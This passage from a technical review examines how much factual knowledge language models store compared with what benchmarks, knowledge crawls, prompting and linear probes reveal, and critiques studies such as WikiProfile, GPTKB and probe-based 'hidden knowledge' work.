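At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits, so answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions convey at most 28,084 bits, or about one part in 500,000 of that capacity. The fraction would be about one part in 200,000 at 0.8 bits per parameter and one part in 900,000 at 3.6. The smallest network that Morris and colleagues trained had about 80,000 parameters and memorised twelve times as many bits as the MMLU answers could convey. The published score is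 a whole number between 0 and 14,042, which takes fewer than 14 bits to write down.

These ratios compare only scale. The capacities are maximums from small models that saw the same data many times, while a commercial model also has to store grammar, phrasing and methods of solving problems. One answer may depend on dozens of stored facts, so the bits in an answer are not just a portion of the bits in the weights. A small sample of questions is also enough to estimate the share of facts a model knows. But the comparison does show that a benchmark can't serve as a full list of what a model stores.

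### Estimating what a model has not yet listed

Ecologists have long estimated how many species a survey missed by counting the species it found only once or twice. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues applied this method to language models. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and kept the names they could match to a page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites. They counted names that matched the same page as one theorem.

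The estimate rests on a short calculation. Suppose a theorem turns up λ times on average in the queries made so far, and that its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. The chance that it has not turned up yet is e^(−λ). The chance that it will turn up in *t* times as many further queries is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which can be written as the series λ*t* − (λ*t*)²/2 + (λ*t*)³/6 and so on. Multiplying the two and adding over all theorems gives the expected number of new ones. With *n*₁ for the number of theorems seen exactly once, *n*₂ for those seen exactly twice, and so on, the result is

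new theorems ≈ *t* *n*₁ − *t*² *n*₂ + *t*³ *n*₃ − …

When the number of queries doubles, *t* is 1 and the formula is *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − …. It breaks down for large *t*. At *t* = 100, the value that Li and colleagues wanted, one theorem seen three times would add a million to the estimate. They therefore used a version called the smoothed Good–Turing estimator, which keeps only the first *k* counts and shrinks their weights.

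| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older GPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, which they take as a sign that the method corrects a misleading count. This is hard to accept because the same table implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows a sixth as many theorems as Mistral 7B, a far smaller and weaker model, and that GPT-4o knows fewer than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. More likely, some models repeat the same famous theorems whenever they get this prompt, so the method measures the variety of a model's lists more than its knowledge of mathematics.

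The team checked the estimator by hiding between half and three quarters of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions came close to the true number. But the largest covered three times the observed data, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times.

The reason for choosing *t* = 100 is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues chose it because the estimates stopped growing at about *t* = 80. The smoothed formula levels off whatever the data, because with *k* = 8 (the best setting for most of the models) the weights on *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ approach 8, −28, 56 and −70 as *t* grows. The plateau is therefore not evidence that a model was running out of theorems. Weights this large also make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the counts. At *t* = 100, ten more theorems seen exactly four times would lower the estimate by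 about 650, more than the whole unseen total for GPT-4o.

Even a reliable estimate would give only a number. It would not identify any of the missing theorems, which would all be of the kind the prompt requested. Li and colleagues also point out that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it.

### Extracting facts by the million

Hu and colleagues took the subjects of their questions from the model's earlier answers. They started by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They required answers in triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". They then used the model to identify the named people, places and things among the objects, and asked about each of those in the same way. The crawl went ten layers deep, took 27 hours and cost $3,500. It produced GPTKB, a collection of 101 million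 triples about 2.9 million subjects.

A second language model checked 1,000 of the triples against web search results and classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the crawl with the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and collected another 100 million triples. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of these were true and 80.5% were either true or plausible.

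Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU and conclude that benchmarks overstate the model's accuracy. But the two figures measure different things. On MMLU the model picks one of four answers to a question someone else chose, while in the crawl it makes its own statements and the judge sees only a few search results. Some of the errors also come from the crawl's processing. When the auditors examined 50 triples they could not verify, 32 had a wrong object and 9 had an obscure, ambiguous or invented subject. The other 9 had a dubious relation, probably because the clean-up step had merged relations that mean different things.

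The crawls reach facts that a test writer would be unlikely to ask about. Of 2,000 subjects sampled from the first crawl, 69.5% had no match in Wikidata, the volunteer-built database behind many factual benchmarks. That crawl also returned 24,000 triples about people's hobbies, a relation Wikidata does not record. The largest factual benchmark in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison has 3.9 million statements. The second crawl is about 25 times as large as that benchmark and 2,000 times as large as the LAMA benchmark.

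Most of this knowledge is encyclopedic, however, because the crawl can only move from one named thing to another. In a sample of 1,000 subjects from the GPT-4.1 crawl, 60% fell under the humanities, 24% under the arts and 0.2% under science. The small share for science does not show that GPT-4.1 knows little science, because methods and explanations do not fit easily into triples about named things.

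A crawl also misses much of what the same model would state on another attempt. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls about ancient Babylon ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using identical settings. Only a third of the named things found in either of two runs appeared in both under exactly the same name. If the two runs were the same size, each missed half of what the other found. Some of the mismatches were different wordings of the same thing, and also counting close matches in meaning raised the overlap to 58%. The overlap was lowest for obscure subjects.

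The amount a model outputs is also a poor guide to how much it knows. Each of the GPT-4.1-mini crawls ended on its own after about 11,700 triples. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples on the same topic, most of them invented, when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) extended the method from triples to whole articles and obtained about a million from GPT-5-mini. They split a sample of the articles into single claims and had another model check each claim against Wikipedia. For a random sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checking model found support for 68.4% of the claims and a contradiction for 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%.

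The amount of hidden knowledge the crawl revealed depends on that last group. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski report that the share of supported claims fell from 94% one link away from the starting subject to 56% six links away, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or below. False claims could have become more common without raising the contradicted share, because a false claim counts as contradicted only if a source addresses it, and there is little source material on obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski suggest at one point that the model was not stating more falsehoods at depth and that the evidence did not cover its obscure knowledge, but elsewhere they accept that the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible invention. They also warn that a fact missing from an article does not show that the model lacks it.

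The capacity estimates suggest how many facts a crawl could be missing. Using press reports that GPT-4o-mini has about 8 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues calculate that it has 79 parameters for each triple they extracted. Models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies needed only about 4 parameters per fact. If both figures held for the same model, it would have room for about 20 times as many facts as the crawl returned. But both figures may be wrong for GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI has not published its size and real training text is much less tidy than the biographies.

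Crawls, like benchmarks, record only what the model writes. If a crawl of Gemma reached the Volvo B58, it would most likely add a triple naming BMW as the maker. That triple would count as an error, and the collection would not include whatever the probe detected in Gemma's hidden states.

### Tests that a model writes

Automatic question writing can extend a test beyond facts. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which a scientist model proposes tasks and a subject model attempts them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. The system kept 1,330 of 5,000 proposed tasks as interestingly different from earlier ones, and these fell into 25 clusters.

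Some of the results would have been hard to predict from a benchmark score. GPT-4o solved a new variant of a well-known logic riddle with 17 clues, but failed at some operations that look trivial. The areas were familiar, including puzzles, programming, mathematics, creative writing and reading legal texts. On this evidence, the system is better at finding unexpected strengths and weaknesses within known areas than at finding new areas.

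The approach has a further weakness for stored facts when the same model writes and answers the questions. A model that cannot recall who makes a certain bus is unlikely to write a question about it, and if it did, it could not give the grader the correct answer. Using a different model as scientist could fill some of these gaps. Saeed and Razniewski started crawls of three models from the same subject, and only 7.3% of the subjects that came up appeared in all three collections, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

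## Why a stored fact may fail to come out as an answer

A model can also fail to answer a question about a fact it stores. This is hard to establish for a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know which facts its training text contained. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem.

### Facts a model can recite but not give as answers

Allen-Zhu and Li ran such an experiment in 2023, before they estimated capacity. They used the same kind of invented biographies, with six sentences about each of 100,000 people, covering details from birth date to employer and place of work. They trained a small model on these texts until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

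The model learned to answer nearly every question about the first half of the biographies, so the question format was not the obstacle. It answered only 9.7% of questions about the second half correctly, although it had memorised those biographies just as well. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text. A model more than five times as large did no better after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

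More variety in the training text solved the problem. The model and the training settings were the same in every row of the table.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, different orders | 70% |
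| Five per person, different wording and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used a nearly linear classifier to predict each attribute from the hidden state at different points in the text. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly from the hidden state after the person's name about 2% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. Its accuracy jumped to almost 100% just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned the employer as the continuation of all the preceding text, as in "the person with this birthday and this degree works at Meta". When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict the employer from the hidden state right after the person's name.

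A question about the employer supplies only the person's name. In the first model, the name doesn't activate the employer feature, so recall fails before interference from other features can affect it. A benchmark would score this model near zero on facts that it could recite word for word if the prompt contained the start of the biography.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training text, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though the text had only one biography of each person. They also found that training on varied biographies of some people made it easier to extract facts about people with only one biography.

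Ordinary training text repeats well-known facts in many wordings, so for those facts it probably resembles the last row of the table. But an obscure fact may appear on only one web page. If the result carries over to large models, they should encode many obscure facts that they cannot recall.

### How many facts commercial models encode but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, from February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues looked for stored facts that fail to come out as answers in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

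Two of the ten questions give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, usually about 100 words. One asks it to continue the sentence, and the other asks who the bassist was. Four more questions leave out the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one of each pair in the article's wording and the other in everyday wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

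The team sampled eight answers to every question, and a model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions that include the article. It counts as known if the model passes all four open questions without the article. The team tested knowledge both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not infer a fact it had not stored.

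| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and thinking reduced this to 11% to 12%. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 pair, date from late 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled less than GPT-5, so newer models do not always do better.

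In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 models, the larger models encoded more facts and also recalled more of the facts they encoded. Direct recall of encoded facts rose from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves what it stores without necessarily improving what it can recall. The share of all facts that were encoded but could not be recalled did rise, from 13% to about 32%, but the smallest model encoded very few facts and so had few it could fail to recall.

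### How much of the gap comes from the test

The definition of knowledge is much stricter than that of encoding, since it requires four successes out of four rather than one out of two. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, with or without the article. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66% of them. Real passes and failures on the same fact tend to go together, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the reported gap must come from the scoring rule.

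Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both questions that ask for the bassist, or the equivalent, for 82.9% of the facts it encoded. It passed both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If the questions had run in the first direction only, GPT-5 would have failed on about 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%. Most benchmarks ask about a fact in one direction, so the 17% figure is probably a better guide to what they miss. Wording seems to matter less than direction. In 104 comparisons, there was no significant difference between the article's wording and everyday wording.

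The article could also help a model work out an answer that it does not store. For example, a hundred words about a 1980s Glasgow band rule out most bassists as possible answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of those that remained, so a weak model can infer little from the context. A stronger model may infer more. Testing a model on articles about events after its training ended would show how often the context is enough by itself.

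The study's main findings held when the team required 99% of the answers to be correct instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, which might favour Google's models, but a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of responses.

After these checks, there is still a gap between encoding and recall, though it is probably smaller than in the headline figures. The facts come from Wikipedia, which training text covers unusually well, so the finding that leading models encode nearly everything applies only to similarly well-covered facts.

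### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how common a fact is, and compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

The team concludes that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recall, whereas earlier studies usually blamed a lack of capacity. The encoding gap between rare and popular facts is small partly because models pass the encoding test nearly every time, which leaves little room for a difference. Rare facts were about eleven times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%, though the lower figure represents only about two facts). Among encoded facts, direct recall failed 2.4 times as often for rare facts as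 for popular ones. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall about six rare facts for every one that it did not encode. This is roughly what the biography experiments would predict for facts that training text states in only one or two ways.

A model may also recall a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot name A when asked about B, which they called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question asked for the item that comes first in the article. Reverse questions caused most of the failures in the larger models. Of the facts they did not know, these models failed only the reverse question for 40% to 50% and failed in both directions for another 15% to 30%.

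The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But the options include the band's name, so a model given "Love and Money" as an option can recall the band's bassist and check whether that name matches the question. It can then choose correctly without any stored link from the bassist to the band.

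Whichever explanation is right, the format changes what a benchmark can detect. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets credit for some facts it could not have produced when asked an open question. Such a test is useful for finding out what a model stores, but it overstates what a user would get from the model in conversation.

### Correct answers among the tokens a model did not choose

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, examined the tokens that greedy decoding does not select in nine open-weight models. Asked for the capital of Washington state, for example, a model answered "Seattle" but also gave "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@*k*, is the share of questions for which at least one of the *k* most likely tokens matches the correct answer. On questions from the DBpedia database, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5.

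Tao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that the models have significantly more factual knowledge than their accuracy shows. The size of the effect is doubtful because the matching rule is very loose. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "used" would match "Volvo Buses". With 100 tokens to choose from, accidental matches are likely. The smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, correctly answered 1.2% of the questions about the most common DBpedia entries, but its Hits@100 on them was 75.3%.

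Loose matching may also explain why rarity made so little difference. For Llama 3 8B, Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% for the most common entries to 87.1% for the rarest. Tao and colleagues take such results to mean that models retain knowledge of rare subjects but fail to express it. Accidental matches would produce a similar pattern, because they don't depend on how common a subject is.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because it scores complete answers. The prompt allowed the models to reply "unsure", and more than half of Llama 3 8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative, such as "unsure" or an empty string. The team blocked the tokens for "unsure", which forced the models to give their next choice. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% on the most common entries and from 6.0% to 12.7% on the rarest. The gains were much smaller for most other models, and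 Llama 2 70B's accuracy barely changed on film questions.

An instruction to admit uncertainty can therefore halve some models' scores on facts they could have stated. The instruction may still be better for users, since forcing models to answer also produces more false answers, but it makes the score a poor measure of stored knowledge. The maker of the Volvo bus is a different case, because Gemma's output probabilities gave almost no sign of it.

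### How thinking helps a model recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the WikiProfile facts that the models encoded but could not recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced the gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5.

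Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistent when they did so, giving the correct answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. They should have become less consistent if thinking had helped by making answers more varied, so that a correct one turned up more often by luck. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, did become less consistent. They were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right nearly every time.

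Questions about the facts in WikiProfile take only one step to answer, so it is not obvious why thinking would help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions and measured how often at least one of *k* answers was correct. The advantage of thinking persisted and often widened as *k* grew, whereas it should have shrunk if thinking only made likely answers more likely. Questions that require several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

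Their first explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation. A model runs another pass through its layers for every token it writes, whatever the token means. To test this explanation, the team replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

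With its real thinking, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets. Meaningless text therefore provided more than three quarters of the benefit when the model was scored on a single answer to each question, but it did worse than real thinking over many attempts.

The content of the thinking also matters, because it often mentions related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thinking and removed any statement that revealed the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question, and the model named the right king. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

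On both sets of questions, the extracted facts helped considerably more than filler and recovered most of the benefit that thinking brings over many attempts. The facts seem to serve the same purpose as the article text in WikiProfile, except that the model writes the context itself.

That context can also mislead it. The team used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each piece of thinking. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set and 71.1% on the second when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, which would explain part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

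A benchmark that allows thinking therefore comes closer to measuring what a model stores, but the model can still store more than its score shows. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They found that the models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve that reasoning.

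### Whether superposition causes these failures

Apart from the classifier in the biography experiments, all of these results come from prompts, answers and output probabilities. They show that a model can fail to recall a fact it encodes, but they don't show what goes wrong inside it or whether superposition is the cause.

Superposition could explain why filler text helps, since extra computation can help separate overlapping features. But extra computation could also help a model recall a fact that is only weakly linked to the question, even if nothing interferes with that fact. Related facts could help by activating a feature that the question alone leaves inactive, as the rest of the biography did for the employer.

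*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at whether sharing goes with poor recall. Each neuron in a model's middle layers has a value vector, a set of weights that determines what the neuron adds to the hidden state. For each of 525 Wikipedia subjects, such as a historical figure, the team found the value vectors most active on questions about that subject. They switched those vectors off and compared the model's accuracy on the subject with its accuracy on unrelated subjects. A large difference, relative to the original accuracy, means the vectors are specialized.

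Across 20 open-weight models, specialization had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on questions about these subjects. Part of this correlation may come from how the team calculated the specialization score. A model that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly can only fall to about 25%, the level of guessing, which limits its specialization score to about 17%, while a model that starts at 80% could have a score as high as 69%. However, the team found a similar pattern with open-ended questions, where guessing is much less of a problem. The more specialized models also tended to be newer, so better training data could have raised both specialization and accuracy.

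To test for a causal link, Hong and colleagues trained two of the models further on new knowledge under controlled conditions. They report that models used knowledge more efficiently when similar facts shared the same vectors. This is the best evidence here that the arrangement of stored knowledge affects recall. However, it concerns weights shared between subjects, which can occur without superposition, as can neurons shared between features.

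## What linear probes find beyond the answers

Researchers have to examine a model's hidden states to find where a fact gets lost. They usually do this with linear probes, like the one that ranked the possible makers of the Volvo bus.

Probes began with image models. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of two image networks to predict what each picture showed. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to language models to predict whether a statement was true. In the same year, Burns and colleagues found a direction for truth without labels, by searching for one along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Orgad and colleagues later probed answers that models had written themselves, using the hidden states at the exact answer tokens.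 They reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

### How researchers build a probe

To train their probe, Gekhman and colleagues took 2,000 questions that the model could already answer and used its own correct answer to each as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled more answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and picked a wrong one. They mostly avoided questions the model could not answer, because the probe might have learned from them to detect whether the model knows the subject, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

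They then ran the model on each question followed by each answer and recorded its hidden states. A probe takes as input the hidden state *h* from one layer, either at one position in the text or averaged over several. Its output is

probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts *w* and *b* to push this probability towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. The weights *w* form a direction, and the output depends only on how far the hidden state extends along it. A simpler method uses the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones as the direction.

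Good results on the training examples mean very little. The hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers, so its probe has 4,097 parameters and only 4,000 training examples, and a linear classifier with that many parameters can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a probe on questions that were not in its training set. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer and chose the best layer using a third set of about 200 questions, because choosing it on the test questions could have favored a layer that scored well by chance.

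### Controls for what a probe might be reading

A probe can pass a held-out test without detecting knowledge stored in the model, because true and false statements often differ in wording and hidden states also encode wording. Researchers can measure how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true by training a classifier on only the text.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies such text-only baselines to a study by Marks and Tegmark, whose probes transferred from plain statements about cities to negated ones. Inserting "not" makes a true statement false, so a baseline that had memorised which city went with which country in the plain statements was right only 35% of the time on the negated ones. The published probes transferred substantially better than the text-only baselines. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a similar check, in which word frequencies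 and text lengths also failed to explain its probe's results.

A second risk is that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading out what the model has learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. An easier version is to shuffle the real labels and retrain the probe many times, which shows what scores can arise by chance.

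Random splits of the data can also give misleading results. If a dataset contains 20 versions of each logical argument, a random split puts some versions in training and others in the test, and the probe may just be recognising the argument. Keeping all versions of an argument on the same side of the split prevents this. Gekhman and colleagues took a similar precaution with their marriage questions. If the training set included "Whom did Anna marry?" with the answer Ben, they kept "Whom did Ben marry?" out of the test set.

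### Ranking answers from inside the model

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may only be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can encode that an answer is doubtful without encoding the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared different answers to the same question.

They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. Their measure, *K*, is the share of these pairs in which a scoring method gives the correct answer the higher score, with ties counting as failures. They calculated *K* for the probe and for three external methods, which use only the model's output probabilities. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method, such as the probe, has a clearly higher average *K* than every external one.

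The first external method uses the probability that the model would write the answer. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, the researchers showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the reply "correct". They applied all the methods to the answers each model produced in 1,000 samples, and added the correct answer from the database if it was missing.

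For the Volvo B58, the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and the four wrong ones make eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Candidates from highest to lowest | Pairs in the right order | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW, Volvo, BMW Group, Stellantis, BMW engines, Volvo Buses | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW, BMW Group, Volvo, Stellantis, BMW engines, Volvo Buses | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
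| Asking whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied), BMW, Volvo, BMW engines, Stellantis | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses, Volvo, BMW Group, BMW engines, BMW, Stellantis | 8 of 8 | 1 |

In the first row, "Volvo" is ahead of three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is ahead of none, which gives three pairs out of eight.

The probe had a higher average *K* than every external method across the study's roughly 1,700 questions. This held for all three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and all four kinds of question, and every difference was statistically significant. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external method's (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. The best external method was always asking the model to check an answer, which worked especially well on Llama.

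For 7.2% of the questions, or about 125 per model, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The bus question is not one of these cases, because Gemma did produce "Volvo". Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the team's counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per marriage question, and random scoring would rarely put the right one first.

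The gains were much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, as someone trying to raise a benchmark score might do. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama, from 18.8% to 22.0% for Mistral and from 22.7% to 23.7% for Gemma. Gemma, which had the largest gap in *K*, gained the least. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 34.5%, 33.9% and 27.6% respectively. The probe could therefore recognise many correct answers that it had no chance to choose, because the models never generated them.

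### A model that answers YES every time

A model can rank answers well while giving the wrong one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied an extreme case of this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, the premises of an argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments covered 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. Every argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a version changed in one point of meaning, usually by negation.

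The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as that of a program that ignores the question.

Villuri and colleagues then trained a probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

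The model's output also contained most of this information. Before choosing a word, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO. This margin was above zero on every question, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would always pick YES if it had to choose between the two. But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887.

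The team fitted a single new threshold of about 2.93, again testing it only on structures that they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This is about as much as any threshold could achieve. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(1.72/√2) ≈ 0.89 and best accuracy = Φ(1.72/2) ≈ 0.81

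where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Both results match the measured values.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. The average margin moved to almost exactly zero, the order of the questions changed only moderately, and accuracy reached about 81%. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 89.8% without reasoning.

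The offset also explained most of the model's sensitivity to the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed much less. A low benchmark score can therefore come from the wording of the question even when the model's output separates right from wrong quite well.

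### What happens in larger models

The team ran the same test on two larger Qwen3 models.

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
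| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the middle model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. This failure to follow the format would look like a loss of ability on a benchmark that checked only for those words.

The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that very little remains hidden at scale, but the task had also become so easy that the margin scored 0.980 in the largest model, and no probe could beat that by more than 0.020. Measured by the share of the margin's ranking errors that the probe removed, the decline was much smaller, from about two thirds in the smallest model to about 40% in the largest.

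Some of the signal also came from something easier to detect than logical validity. A probe given only the conclusion, without the premises, still reached 0.817, presumably because changing a sentence often makes it less plausible. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, this probe fell to 0.592, while a probe also given the premises reached 0.915. The model was therefore checking some conclusions against the premises, but the overall figure of 0.964 overstates how well it did so.

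### Three regimes

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to explain why an answer carries no information.

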